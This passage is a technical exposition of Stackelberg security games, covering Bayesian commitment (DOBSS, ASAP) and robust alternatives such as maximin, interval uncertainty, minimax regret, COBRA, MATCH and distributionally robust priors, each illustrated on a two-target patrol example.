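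Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to solve the resulting game with one linear program per plan. Let *x*(*i*) be the probability that the leader uses pure strategy *i*, and let *R*(*i*, *j*) and *C*(*i*, *j*) be the payoffs to the leader and follower when the follower uses plan *j*. For each *j*, the leader solves

maximize Σ*ᵢ* *R*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*)

subject to Σ*ᵢ* *C*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*) ≥ Σ*ᵢ* *C*(*i*, *k*) *x*(*i*) for every other plan *k*,

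with probabilities that are non-negative and add up to 1. The constraints restrict the leader to strategies against which plan *j* is a best response. The leader then adopts the best of the solutions. For the two-target game the programs are small enough to solve by hand.

| Type X attacks | Type Y attacks | Range of *c* | Defender's expected loss | Best *c* in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 to 0.2 | 3(1 − *c*) | 0.2 (loss 2.4) |
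| B | A | 0.2 to 0.75 | *qc* + 3(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) | Depends on *q* |
| B | B | 0.75 to 1 | *c* | 0.75 (loss 0.75) |
| A | B | None | – | – |

The expected loss in the second row is 3(1 − *q*) + (4*q* − 3)*c*. If *q* is below 3/4, the loss falls as *c* rises, so the defender chooses *c* = 0.75 and loses 0.75. If *q* is above 3/4, the loss rises with *c*, so the defender chooses *c* = 0.2 and expects to lose 0.2*q* + 2.4(1 − *q*). If *q* is 3/4, every *c* from 0.2 to 0.75 gives the same expected loss.

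A small change in *q* can therefore cause a large change in the best strategy. A defender who thinks *q* is 0.74 should guard A three days in four, while one who thinks it is 0.76 should guard A one day in five. This happens because the expected loss is a straight line between the points where a type switches targets, so the minimum is always at one of those points.

The expected loss itself does not jump, so a small error in the prior adds little to it. A larger error can add much more, especially if the defender overestimates *q*. If the defender believes *q* is 0.8 when it is really 0.6, it chooses *c* = 0.2 and loses 1.08 on average instead of 0.75. If it believes *q* is 0.6 when it is really 0.8, it loses 0.75 instead of 0.64.

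The solution for high *q* also assumes that type X breaks a tie in the defender's favour. When *c* is 0.2, X expects 0.8 from either target, but the defender loses 0.2 on average if X attacks B and 2.4 if it attacks A. Raising *c* to 0.21 makes X strictly prefer B, and at *q* = 0.9 this raises the expected loss only from 0.42 to 0.426. The tie at *c* = 0.75 is harmless because the defender loses the same amount whichever option type Y chooses.

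*Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (De Nittis, 2018) considers favourable tie-breaking unlikely in real applications. It gives an exact algorithm for games equivalent to Bayesian ones in which followers break ties against the leader. Against such followers, the two-target game has no exact optimum when *q* is above 3/4, because the defender wants *c* as close to 0.2 as possible but must not reach it.

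### Why the problem grows so quickly

The weakness of the Harsanyi transformation is the number of plans it creates. If each of *L* types has *Q* possible actions, the combined adversary has *Q*^*L* plans. Two targets and two types give four plans, but seven targets and eight types give 5,764,801. The leader would have to solve a linear program for each plan, and each program would need a constraint for almost every other plan.

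Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that finding the leader's best commitment in a Bayesian game is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every such game in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With only one type, their linear programs find the best commitment in polynomial time. Later results show that with many types, even a good approximation is often NP-hard to find.

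### How DOBSS avoids the transformation

Paruchuri and colleagues published a more compact method, DOBSS ("Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver"), in the 2008 paper that contains the two-row commitment game. DOBSS solves one larger program, in which the leader chooses its strategy and constraints force each type to respond optimally.

Consider a single type first. If the leader's strategy *x* is fixed, the follower chooses probabilities *y*(*j*) for its actions by solving a linear program:

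maximize Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ᵢ* *C*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*) *y*(*j*)

subject to Σ*ⱼ* *y*(*j*) = 1 and *y*(*j*) ≥ 0.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to find the smallest number *v* such that

*v* ≥ Σ*ᵢ* *C*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*) for every action *j*.

That number is simply the follower's payoff from its best action. The two programs are linked by a condition known as complementary slackness:

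*y*(*j*) [*v* − Σ*ᵢ* *C*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*)] = 0 for every *j*.

The follower can thus give positive probability only to actions that earn it *v*. Since some pure strategy is always a best response, the program can require every *y*(*j*) to be 0 or 1. The optimality conditions then become a pair of linear inequalities,

0 ≤ *v* − Σ*ᵢ* *C*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*) ≤ (1 − *y*(*j*)) *M*,

where *M* is a large constant. If the follower chooses action *j*, then *y*(*j*) = 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so the action must earn the maximum. If it doesn't choose *j*, the right-hand side is *M* and imposes no real restriction. When the follower's payoffs run from 0 to 1, *M* = 1 is large enough.

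The leader maximizes Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *R*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*) *y*(*j*) under these constraints. Because *x* and *y* are both variables in the leader's program, the solver picks whichever of the follower's best responses gives the leader the highest payoff. The method therefore assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

To handle several types, DOBSS adds one block of constraints for each. Type *t* has its own reply *y*ₜ and its own best payoff *v*ₜ, but all types face the same *x*. If *p*ₜ is the probability of type *t*, the leader's objective is

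Σₜ Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *p*ₜ *R*ₜ(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*) *y*ₜ(*j*).

Paruchuri and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as the transformed game. A plan for the combined adversary lists one action per type, and its payoff is a weighted sum of the types' payoffs. If one type could improve by changing its action, the combined adversary could improve by changing that entry in its plan. A plan is therefore optimal exactly when each type's action is optimal, so the program can check each type separately.

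One difficulty remains, because the objective multiplies variables together. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable, *z*ₜ(*i*, *j*) = *x*(*i*) *y*ₜ(*j*), which makes the objective linear. The new variables have to behave like products, and the following constraints ensure that they do:

- for each type, the *z*ₜ(*i*, *j*) add up to 1;
- the entries for action *j* add up to at least *y*ₜ(*j*), so all the probability goes to the one action that the type chooses;
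- for each leader strategy *i*, Σ*ⱼ* *z*ₜ(*i*, *j*) is the same for every type.

The last sum equals *x*(*i*), so it can replace *x*(*i*) in the optimality conditions. The constraint on this sum prevents the leader from using a different strategy against each type, which would require knowing the adversary's type in advance. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers), which commercial software can solve.

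With *K* leader strategies, DOBSS has *KQL* continuous variables and *QL* binary ones. Suppose a patrol visits two of seven houses in order, which gives 42 routes, and faces eight types of robber. DOBSS then needs 2,352 continuous variables and 56 binary ones, instead of the 5,764,801 linear programs.

DOBSS still takes exponential time in the worst case, because its binary variables can represent any of the *Q*^*L* plans and a solver may have to try them all. In practice, solvers use branch and bound, which fixes some of the binary variables, calculates the highest payoff that the plans with those values could give, and skips those plans if a known solution is already as good. The older method has to go through every plan, and its linear programs are far larger than those in DOBSS.

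### Simpler strategies and false reports of failure

A year before DOBSS, the same group introduced ASAP (Agent Security via Approximate Policies). It limits the leader to probabilities that are multiples of 1/*k*, for a whole number *k* chosen in advance. With *k* = 3, for example, a patrol could take one route with probability 2/3 and another with 1/3. Paruchuri and colleagues wanted strategies that a real organization could easily understand and carry out.

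The restriction also makes ties less likely. A leader who can choose any probability will go to the point where a type is about to switch, but a leader with a limited set of probabilities usually has to stop before it. If *q* = 0.9 and *k* = 3 in the two-target game, the best available choice is *c* = 1/3. The leader's loss is then 0.5 instead of 0.42, but type X strictly prefers B.

ASAP uses almost the same program as DOBSS, except that the *z* variables must also be integers. With seven houses and eight types, ASAP has 2,408 integer variables and DOBSS has 56. Paruchuri and colleagues attribute ASAP's difficulty solving large problems to these extra integer variables. On some games, the software reported that no solution existed.

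Such a report is always wrong if *M* is large enough, because any allowed mixture for the leader, together with each type's best response to it, satisfies all the constraints. The failure must therefore come from the computation, perhaps from rounding errors, although the group did not identify the exact cause.

### The patrolling experiments

Both methods were built for a game in which a patrol visits two houses in order and a robber, who knows how likely the patrol is to take each route, chooses one house to rob. The robber takes the goods if the house is not on the patrol's route. Otherwise, the patrol may catch the robber, and is more likely to do so at the first house it visits than at the second. The payoffs depend on the value of the goods to each side, the robber's penalty for being caught and the patrol's reward for an arrest.

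Paruchuri and colleagues illustrate the game with two types of robber, but every payoff for the second type is 0.1 higher than for the first, so the two types would always choose the same house. Adding a type changes the defender's problem only if that type can respond differently or if its attacks harm the defender by a different amount.

In the 2008 tests, Paruchuri and colleagues compared DOBSS and ASAP with two methods that need the Harsanyi transformation. One was Conitzer and Sandholm's linear programs, and the other was MIP-Nash, which finds the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader when both players move simultaneously. They varied the number of houses from two to seven and the number of adversary types from one to 14, with 20 random games for each setting. They made the additional types by adding random amounts to the payoffs in a base case, and stopped any run that reached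 30 minutes.

| Houses | Methods using the transformation | DOBSS | ASAP: games with no solution reported | ASAP: average loss of payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 types in about 1,000 seconds | 14 types in under 0.1 seconds | – | 0.5% |
| 3 | Up to 7 types | 14 types in under 10 seconds | – | 9.1% |
| 4 | Up to 5 types | 14 types within 400 seconds | 15% with 8 types | 13.3% |
| 5 | Not tested | Up to 12 types | Over 12.5% on average | – |
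| 6 | Not tested | Up to 9 types | 18% on average | – |
| 7 | Not tested | Up to 8 types | 20% on average | – |

With five or more houses, ASAP took on average 62 per cent longer than DOBSS. The true gap may be larger, because ASAP could stop early with the incorrect result that a game had no solution. Its failure rates generally rose with the number of types, and with 10 to 14 types they averaged 16, 29 and 25 per cent for five, six and seven houses. Some of these figures are upper limits, because they include runs that timed out and might have found a solution later.

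ASAP's loss of payoff is harder to interpret because Paruchuri and colleagues gave each failed run a payoff of zero. Much of the 13.3 per cent loss with four houses may therefore come from failures rather than from the restriction to simple strategies. In the 2007 tests, ASAP stayed close to the optimum wherever they could calculate it. Allowing probabilities in steps of 1/10 instead of 1/80 reduced the payoff by at most 4 per cent.

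The two studies also differ on the value of committing first. In the 2008 study, the best Nash equilibrium did as well as the best commitment with two or three houses, but almost 8 per cent worse with four. In the 2007 study, the equilibrium did worse than ASAP with three houses as well, but that comparison covered only three random scenarios of each size.

The 2007 tests included a patrol that chose among its routes with equal probability. Paruchuri and colleagues had expected it to do reasonably well because of their earlier work on entropy, but it earned less than every other method. This is evidence that modelling the adversary helps when the model is correct, as it was in these simulations, where the robbers had exactly the payoffs and type probabilities that the defender used to plan its patrols.

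DOBSS is also the core of the scheduling system that the Los Angeles airport began using in August 2007, as Paruchuri and colleagues report.

### When the payoffs are uncertain

A short list of types is a crude way to describe uncertainty about payoffs. An expert who thinks a target is worth "about 7, give or take 1" to an attacker has a range in mind. Kiekintveld and colleagues therefore let the defender describe each of the attacker's payoffs with a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, which makes the number of possible types infinite.

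The defender has *m* identical guards and chooses coverage probabilities *c*ₜ for the targets, which add up to at most *m*. (The subscript *t* now refers to a target.) Let *X*ₜ be the attacker's expected payoff from target *t* at the current coverage. It is uncertain because the payoffs behind it are. The probability of an attack on *t* is

*a*ₜ = Pr(*X*ₜ > *X*ₛ for every other target *s*).

The defender chooses the coverage that maximizes

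Σₜ *a*ₜ [*c*ₜ *U*ᶜ(*t*) + (1 − *c*ₜ) *U*ᵘ(*t*)],

where *U*ᶜ(*t*) and *U*ᵘ(*t*) are its own payoffs from an attack on *t* when the target is covered and uncovered.

Kiekintveld and colleagues know of no exact method for this problem, so they tried five approximations. One draws a few random attackers and solves the resulting game exactly, as DOBSS does, but it could handle only seven attackers. The most successful, Greedy Monte Carlo, draws up to 10,000 attackers and starts with no coverage. It then adds coverage in small steps, each time to the target where it most improves the defender's expected payoff, tracking which attackers would switch targets as a result.

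They compared these methods with two simpler defenders. One covered every target equally, and the other replaced each distribution with its average and planned as if that figure were certain. They ran 100 random games with five targets and one guard at each level of uncertainty, and tested every strategy against 100,000 simulated attackers. The defender who planned with averages did very badly, often worse than the one who covered every target equally. The seven-attacker method did somewhat better. The other four approximations did much better still, and their results were usually within 0.05 of one another.

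The two-target game suggests why planning for an average can be so harmful. Suppose the defender knows that it faces type X but is unsure how much X values target A. The value is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so it averages 1. A defender who plans for a value of 1 chooses *c* = 0.2, the point at which X would switch targets, and expects to lose 0.2. Half the time, however, X values A at more than 1 and attacks it, so the real expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.3. An even patrol would lose only 0.5, because X would always attack B. The best choice is *c* = 3/11, which is just enough to make X attack B whatever value it places on A, and loses about 0.27.

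In larger games, with up to 100 targets and guards for a fifth of them, planning with averages did somewhat better than equal coverage, and greedy Monte Carlo did best by a clear margin. As in the earlier experiments, the simulated attackers came from the distributions that the defender had assumed. The tests therefore show how much a defender loses by ignoring known uncertainty, but not how much it loses if those distributions are wrong.

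The continuous model also leaves out any correlation between an attacker's payoffs at different targets, which a list of types can include. The formula that Kiekintveld and colleagues derive for *a*ₜ multiplies the probabilities for different targets, which treats these payoffs as independent. But an attacker who wants publicity will probably value every famous target more highly, and a defender can represent that preference by making such an attacker one of its types.

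### Adversaries who are not on the list

The Bayesian method gives the defender the best strategy against the types it has listed, but an unlisted adversary may behave quite differently. If the defender lists only type X, it chooses *c* = 0.2. If an unlisted adversary then attacks A, the defender loses 2.4 on average, compared with 1.5 under an even patrol, which requires no model of the adversary.

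An unlisted adversary may choose a different target from a listed one even if their preferences are almost identical. At *c* = 0.2, an adversary attacks B only if it values B at least four times as highly as A. Type X values B exactly four times as highly and attacks it, but an adversary that values B 3.9 times as highly attacks A. Moving *c* away from the switching point helps here for the same reason that it helps with uncertain payoffs.

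The defender can also widen its list of types to a continuous distribution over payoffs, which covers every payoff in its range, including combinations that no expert would have thought to list. In both kinds of game, however, the adversary chooses from a fixed set of targets, so neither game covers other actions, such as ambushing the patrol itself.

The defender can also add a catch-all type for "anyone else" and assume that it wants to do as much harm as possible. Type Y can serve as the catch-all in the two-target game because its gains equal the defender's losses. If the defender gives Y a probability of 20 per cent, the best strategy is still *c* = 0.2, the same as without Y. The catch-all has no effect until its probability exceeds 25 per cent, when the best strategy jumps to *c* = 0.75. A defender who considers outsiders possible but unlikely therefore gets no protection from including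 them, because minimizing the average loss allows a large loss that the defender considers rare.

These replies all require the defender to assign probabilities to adversaries it knows little about. In *A Unifying Methodology for Confronting Uncertainties in Security Games* (2015), Nguyen treats the choice between probabilistic models and robust methods, which need no prior, as generally depending on how much data the defender has.

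## Guarding against the worst case within stated limits

A defender who has no basis for a prior may still know some limits on what the adversary can want or do. Robust methods use only those limits. The defender describes a set of possible adversaries, without saying how likely each one is, and picks the strategy whose worst outcome over the set is best. This means a harmful adversary in the set is not discounted for seeming unlikely. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, prefer this approach for counter-terrorism, where there may be too little data to estimate a prior. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, add the practical reason that experts find it easier to state a range than a whole distribution.

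### Maximin

To find the maximin strategy, the defender needs only a list of possible attacks and its own payoff from each. Using the earlier notation, it solves one linear program:

maximize γ

subject to Σ*ᵢ* *R*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*) ≥ γ for every action *j*,

where the *x*(*i*) are probabilities. The follower's payoffs do not appear, so there are no best responses to work out, and a computer can solve the program in polynomial time.

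In the two-target game, guarding A more often lowers the average loss from an attack on A, 3(1 − *c*), but raises the average loss from an attack on B, *c*. The defender minimizes the larger of these losses by making them equal, at *c* = 0.75, and then loses 0.75 on average whatever the adversary wants. An even patrol is more random, but it loses 1.5 on average if the adversary attacks A.

If the adversary is of type X, a defender with this protection loses much more than the 0.2 that a defender who knew the type would lose. A maximin defender guards each target according to the loss an attack there would cause, even if no attacker is interested in it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the resulting strategies can be "extremely conservative".

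### Ranges for the adversary's payoffs

Kiekintveld and colleagues let the defender state a lowest and a highest value for each of the attacker's payoffs. For a given coverage, these intervals imply a lowest and a highest expected payoff from each target *t*, written *l*(*t*) and *h*(*t*). The attacker can be sure of getting at least

*G* = max over *t* of *l*(*t*).

A target with *h*(*t*) below *G* can never be the attacker's best choice. Any other target could be the best choice if its payoffs are as high as the intervals allow and the payoffs of all the rest are as low as possible. The targets that could be the best choice form the potential attack set, and the defender chooses the coverage that maximizes its own worst expected payoff over that set.

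Suppose the attacker values A at 1 to 1.5 and B at 3 to 4. If *c* = 0.3, the attacker expects between 0.7 and 1.05 from A and between 0.9 and 1.2 from B, so it might attack either, and the defender could lose 2.1. If *c* = 0.34, the attacker expects at most 0.99 from A and at least 1.02 from B, so no attacker within the intervals would choose A. The defender then loses 0.34, less than half of what it loses under maximin.

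The potential attack set depends on the coverage, so a single linear program cannot solve the problem. Kiekintveld and colleagues instead search for the highest payoff *D* that the defender can guarantee. For each trial value of *D*, the algorithm finds the least coverage that would secure it:

1. It picks one target as the source of *G*. This target is certain to be in the potential attack set, so it gets just enough coverage to give the defender *D* if an attack comes there. Any more would lower *G* and make the other targets harder to rule out.
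2. Each other target can be made safe in two ways. The defender can cover it enough to get *D* from an attack there, or enough to bring *h*(*t*) below *G* so that nobody attacks it. The algorithm takes the cheaper option.
3. It adds coverage to any target whose *l*(*t*) would otherwise exceed *G*.
4. If the total is no more than the number of guards, *D* is achievable. If not, the algorithm tries another target as the source of *G*.

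If no target works, *D* is too high. Halving the range of possible values at each trial finds the best *D* to within ε in time proportional to *n*² log(1/ε), where *n* is the number of targets. For the first option in step 2, the least coverage is (*D* − *U*ᵘ(*t*)) / (*U*ᶜ(*t*) − *U*ᵘ(*t*)), or zero if that is negative. The published formula subtracts this fraction from 1, which must be a mistake, because a target would then need no coverage to guarantee the payoff it gives when fully covered.

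The algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact mixed-integer program needed for 300 targets. In 200 random games, wider intervals slightly reduced the defender's payoff against attackers with the expected preferences but raised it against an attacker who always chose the most harmful target.

Kiekintveld and colleagues also used intervals as a quick substitute for probability distributions, with each interval extending a set number of standard deviations either side of the mean. The intervals did better than greedy Monte Carlo when payoffs were uniformly distributed and slightly worse when they followed a bell curve. But the researchers had "no obvious way" to choose the width, so they tried eight settings and kept the best for each kind of game. A defender who doesn't know the distribution cannot tune the width like this.

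### Minimax regret

Maximin judges a strategy by how much the defender loses, although some of the loss may be unavoidable. Regret counts only the avoidable part. It is the difference between what the defender gets and what it could have got by knowing the adversary's payoffs in advance. If *u*(*x*, *v*) is the defender's payoff from strategy *x* against an adversary with payoffs *v*, the minimax regret strategy solves

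min over *x* of max over *v* of [ max over *x*′ of *u*(*x*′, *v*) − *u*(*x*, *v*) ].

Suppose the defender knows that it faces either X or Y. Its lowest possible loss is 0.2 against X and 0.75 against Y. For *c* between 0.2 and 0.75, X attacks B and Y attacks A, so the regrets are

- against X, *c* − 0.2;
- against Y, 3(1 − *c*) − 0.75 = 2.25 − 3*c*.

They are equal at *c* = 0.6125, where both are 0.4125.

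| Strategy | *c* | Loss against X | Loss against Y | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against X | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.65 |
| Even patrol | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Minimax regret | 0.6125 | 0.6125 | 1.1625 | 0.4125 |
| Maximin | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Maximin is more cautious because type Y alone determines the maximin strategy. Y can inflict a loss of at least 0.75 whatever strategy the defender uses. Once the defender subtracts this unavoidable loss, the avoidable loss against X also matters, so the defender moves some coverage from A to B.

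The minimax regret strategy is not obviously better than maximin. It loses 0.4125 more against Y and only 0.1375 less against X. It does better on average only if the probability of X is above 3/4, and in that case *c* = 0.2 is better still. No prior makes the minimax regret choice of 0.6125 better than both alternatives. It suits a defender who has no idea which type is more likely and wants to limit worst-case regret.

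If the defender knows only that A is worth 1 to 3 to the adversary and B 1 to 4, the best choice becomes *c* = 0.64, with a regret of 0.44. Regret is largest against X and against an adversary who barely prefers A at this coverage. The defender loses 1.08 to the second adversary, but guarding A slightly more often would have diverted the attack to B and cut the loss to about 0.64.

*Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) introduced the first algorithms for minimax regret in security games. Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues extended the method to wildlife protection in *Making the most of Our Regrets*. Rangers may be unsure of both sides' payoffs because they don't know how many animals live in each area. The payoffs can take infinitely many values within their intervals, so the algorithm starts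 with a small sample. It finds the strategy with the lowest maximum regret over the sample, searches the full intervals for the payoffs that make this strategy look worst, adds them to the sample, and repeats. The sample gives a lower bound on the minimax regret and the search gives an upper bound, and the algorithm stops when the two meet. The researchers also use regret to decide which areas a drone should survey next to narrow the intervals.

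### Adversaries who make mistakes

An adversary can also surprise the defender by choosing badly, even if the defender has modelled the adversary's payoffs correctly. To handle this, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) developed a method called COBRA ("Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption") in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*. They assume that the adversary may take any action that gives it within ε of its best payoff, and they maximize the defender's worst payoff over those actions. Their optimization program allows each adversary type several active responses instead of one, and caps the defender's payoff at the lowest that any of them would give.

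Suppose the defender knows that it faces type X. Attacking A instead of B lowers X's payoff by 4*c* − (1 − *c*) = 5*c* − 1. To keep A out of X's near-optimal actions, the defender needs *c* = (1 + ε)/5, which is 0.3 when ε = 0.5. The coverage of A rises with ε until ε reaches 2.75. Beyond that point, the defender loses more by ruling out A than it gains, so it uses the maximin strategy.

COBRA also models how people misjudge odds. People who know nothing about a set of events tend to treat them as equally likely, and they are slow to abandon that view as evidence comes in. Pita and colleagues therefore assume that a follower who faces probabilities *x*(*i*) over *K* strategies perceives

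*x*′(*i*) = α/*K* + (1 − α)*x*(*i*),

where α is close to 1 if the follower has seen little and close to 0 if it has watched for a long time.

In COBRA, allowing for ε makes the defender safer, but allowing for α exploits an assumed weakness and makes the defender more vulnerable if the adversary doesn't have it. If α = 0.2, a defender facing X can reduce *c* to 0.125, because X will perceive it as 0.2 and still attack B. The defender's expected loss then falls from 0.2 to 0.125. But if X perceives the odds correctly, it attacks A and the defender loses 2.625.

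A further weakness of COBRA is that it gives no protection against mistakes larger than ε. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, point out that such a mistake can be arbitrarily bad for the defender. Their alternative, MATCH, limits the damage in proportion to the mistake. If the attacker gives up 2 by choosing the wrong target, the defender may lose at most 2β more than it expected. When X attacks A instead of B, the defender's extra loss is 3(1 − *c*) − *c* = 3 − 4*c*. MATCH therefore requires

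3 − 4*c* ≤ β(5*c* − 1), or *c* ≥ (3 + β)/(4 + 5β).

With β = 1, this gives *c* = 4/9. As β approaches zero, the strategy approaches maximin, and as β grows, it approaches the best commitment against a perfectly rational X.

The main alternative to these robust methods is quantal response, which gives every mistake a probability. If *V*ₜ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *t*, it attacks *t* with probability

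*e*^(λ*V*ₜ) / Σₛ *e*^(λ*V*ₛ).

An attacker with λ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large λ almost always makes the best choice. The defender minimizes its average loss, weighted by the probability of each choice the attacker could make.

| Method, against type X | *c* | Loss if X attacks B | Loss if X attacks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best commitment | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.40 |
| COBRA, ε = 0.5, α = 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
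| Quantal response, λ = 5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.95 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.67 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.31 |

The quantal strategy depends heavily on λ. A defender who plans for λ = 5 when the true value is 1 loses about 0.86 on average instead of 0.67, which is worse than maximin. Pita and colleagues also criticize the method for this dependence and add that it is slow to compute. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) note in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* that MATCH outperformed the leading modelled method in a test with human subjects.

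Rangers in a Ugandan park recorded 2,352 poaching attacks in 2012. Nguyen and colleagues found that quantal response predicted the sites of these attacks better than a model in which poachers pick at random among near-optimal targets. A model of perfectly rational poachers did very badly. This counts against near-optimal response as a description of poachers, but COBRA works as long as the attacks fall within the near-optimal band, however the attacker chooses among the targets in it.

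### Combining several kinds of error

A defender may face several of these errors at once. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) sort them into three groups: errors in the attacker's payoffs, errors in the defender's strategy as guards carry it out or as the attacker observes it, and departures from rationality. For the last group they use a weak assumption called monotonicity, under which the attacker is at least as likely to attack a target that offers it more as one that offers it less.

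Errors in carrying out and observing a strategy add up. Suppose the coverage of A may differ from the plan by 0.05, and X may misread the actual coverage by another 0.05. To be sure that X perceives at least 0.2, the defender has to plan for 0.3. The defender can then lose up to 0.35 if the guards also cover B less often than planned.

Only a finite number of different constraints on the attacker's behaviour can apply, so the unified method divides the possible strategies into regions where the same constraints apply. Finding the best strategy within one region is a simpler problem, and one mixed-integer program can search all the regions together. In games with six targets, payoffs between −10 and 10 and small errors of all three kinds, this method guaranteed the defender a payoff of about 0.19. Methods that handled only one kind of error guaranteed between −0.06 and −0.97. This advantage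 is expected, because the test measured exactly what the unified method maximizes. With large errors of every kind, the full method took 85 seconds for nine targets. A faster version for rational attackers, which extends the interval algorithm, solved games with 320 targets in 0.05 seconds.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, cover all these errors with one number. If the defender's estimates of the follower's payoffs are each wrong by at most *d*, the follower's true best response looks at most 2*d* worse than the best one on the defender's estimates. Misperceived odds have a similar effect. The leader can therefore ignore the cause of a deviation and limit only its size. With *f* for the follower's payoff and *u* for the leader's, the follower's possible responses are

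BR_δ(*x*) = { *j* : *f*(*x*, *j*) > max over *k* of *f*(*x*, *k*) − δ },

and a robust Stackelberg equilibrium maximizes the minimum of *u*(*x*, *j*) over this set.

This is almost COBRA with α = 0, but the strict inequality matters because some games would have no optimal strategy if the set also included responses exactly δ worse than the best. Against X, for example, the leader would want *c* as close as possible to (1 + δ)/5 but could not use that value. Gan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists under their definition. They also find that COBRA treats ties inconsistently, since the follower breaks them against the leader inside the band but in the leader's favour at the edge.

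As δ grows, the leader's payoff falls from its strong Stackelberg value to its maximin value. For small δ, the loss depends on how strongly the leader can make the follower prefer each action. Let Δ be the largest margin such that, for every follower action, some leader strategy makes that action best by at least Δ. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is less than Δ, the leader's robust payoff is at most δ/Δ below its strong Stackelberg value.

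The proof mixes the leader's ordinary best commitment with a second strategy, played with probability δ/Δ, that makes the desired response best by Δ. The mixture makes that response best by at least δ. Against X, the ordinary commitment is *c* = 0.2, and the second strategy is to always guard A, which makes B better by 4. Playing the second strategy with probability δ/4 gives *c* = 0.2 + 0.2δ, which is the robust optimum here.

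Bulinski and colleagues also recommend this as a remedy for the unstable commitments they describe. In the two-row commitment game, a leader who allows for δ = 0.03 plays the first row with probability 0.657 instead of 2/3. Its guaranteed payoff is 3.657, only 0.01 below the optimum, and a follower who gives up 0.02 no longer does any damage. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) moves the commitment away from the switching point in the same way, for followers who must estimate the leader's probabilities from a limited number of observations.

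Gan and colleagues prove that computing the equilibrium is NP-hard in general, even to within 1/(2*n*) of the optimum, where *n* is the number of follower actions. Their exact method takes roughly twice as long with each extra action, but they also give an approximation that runs much faster than exponential time. Security games with interchangeable guards are easier because near-optimal responses are a special case of interval payoffs, so the fast interval algorithm applies.

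Other work extends robust commitment beyond one-shot games with a single follower. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) studies games with a sequence of moves and shows that interval payoffs barely increase the size of the program. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) considers several followers in continuous time. Even perfectly rational followers may settle on any of several equilibria among themselves, so the leader plans for the worst one.

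### Between a prior and the worst case

A defender may have a rough idea of the probabilities of different adversary types without trusting them fully. In a distributionally robust game, the defender specifies a set of possible priors and maximizes its expected payoff under the worst of them. *Computing the optimal distributionally-robust strategy to commit to* (Ananthanarayanan and Kroer, 2022) studies how a defender can commit to a strategy in such a game. The problem reduces to the ordinary Bayesian game if the set contains a single prior, and to the worst case over types if it contains every prior.

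In the two-target game, the worst prior is the one with the lowest probability of X. A defender who is sure only that this probability is between 0.7 and 0.9 acts as if it were 0.7 and chooses *c* = 0.75. If the range is 0.76 to 0.9, the defender chooses *c* = 0.2. The strategy therefore jumps when the lowest probability passes 3/4, the same threshold as in the Bayesian game.

A penalty can replace the sharp edge of the set. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, lets each player consider every distribution but penalizes those that are far from its best estimate. The main example measures distance by relative entropy, with a parameter θ that sets how cautious the player is. Sinha applies this to uncertain conditions, such as where elephants will be, but the same criterion works for an uncertain type. If *q* is the estimated probability of X, the defender minimizes

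(1/θ) ln[ *q* *e*^(θ*c*) + (1 − *q*) *e*^(3θ(1 − *c*)) ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*c* = 3/4 + (1/4θ) ln[3(1 − *q*)/*q*],

as long as the result is between 0.2 and 0.75. With *q* = 0.9, the defender keeps to the Bayesian choice of 0.2 until θ reaches about 0.5. It chooses 0.48 when θ = 1 and 0.61 when θ = 2, and approaches maximin as θ grows. A catch-all type with a probability of 10 per cent, which made no difference in the Bayesian game, now affects the patrol.

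Sinha proves that even approximate solutions are NP-hard to find in general. In a model using data from 1,592 sightings of collared elephants in Lobéké National Park, more risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more places. Planning for the players' attitudes to risk helped the rangers most when each patrol could visit only one place, and the gain was close to zero when a joint patrol could cover up to seven.

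### Choosing the limits

If the limits are wide enough to include an adversary whose gains are proportional to the defender's losses, the defender cannot guarantee itself more than maximin does, because this adversary makes the most harmful attack available against any strategy. The ranges of 1 to 3 for A and 1 to 4 for B include such an adversary, type Y, so the interval method still gives *c* = 0.75 even though the ranges rule out many others. In this game, intervals improve on maximin only if they exclude every adversary that values A exactly three times as highly as B.

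Minimax regret makes more use of wide limits, but it has no advantage when there are no limits. Without them, the adversary might care only about A or only about B. A defender who knew which could guard that target permanently and lose nothing. Any loss suffered by a defender who doesn't know is therefore avoidable, so regret equals loss and the answer is again *c* = 0.75.

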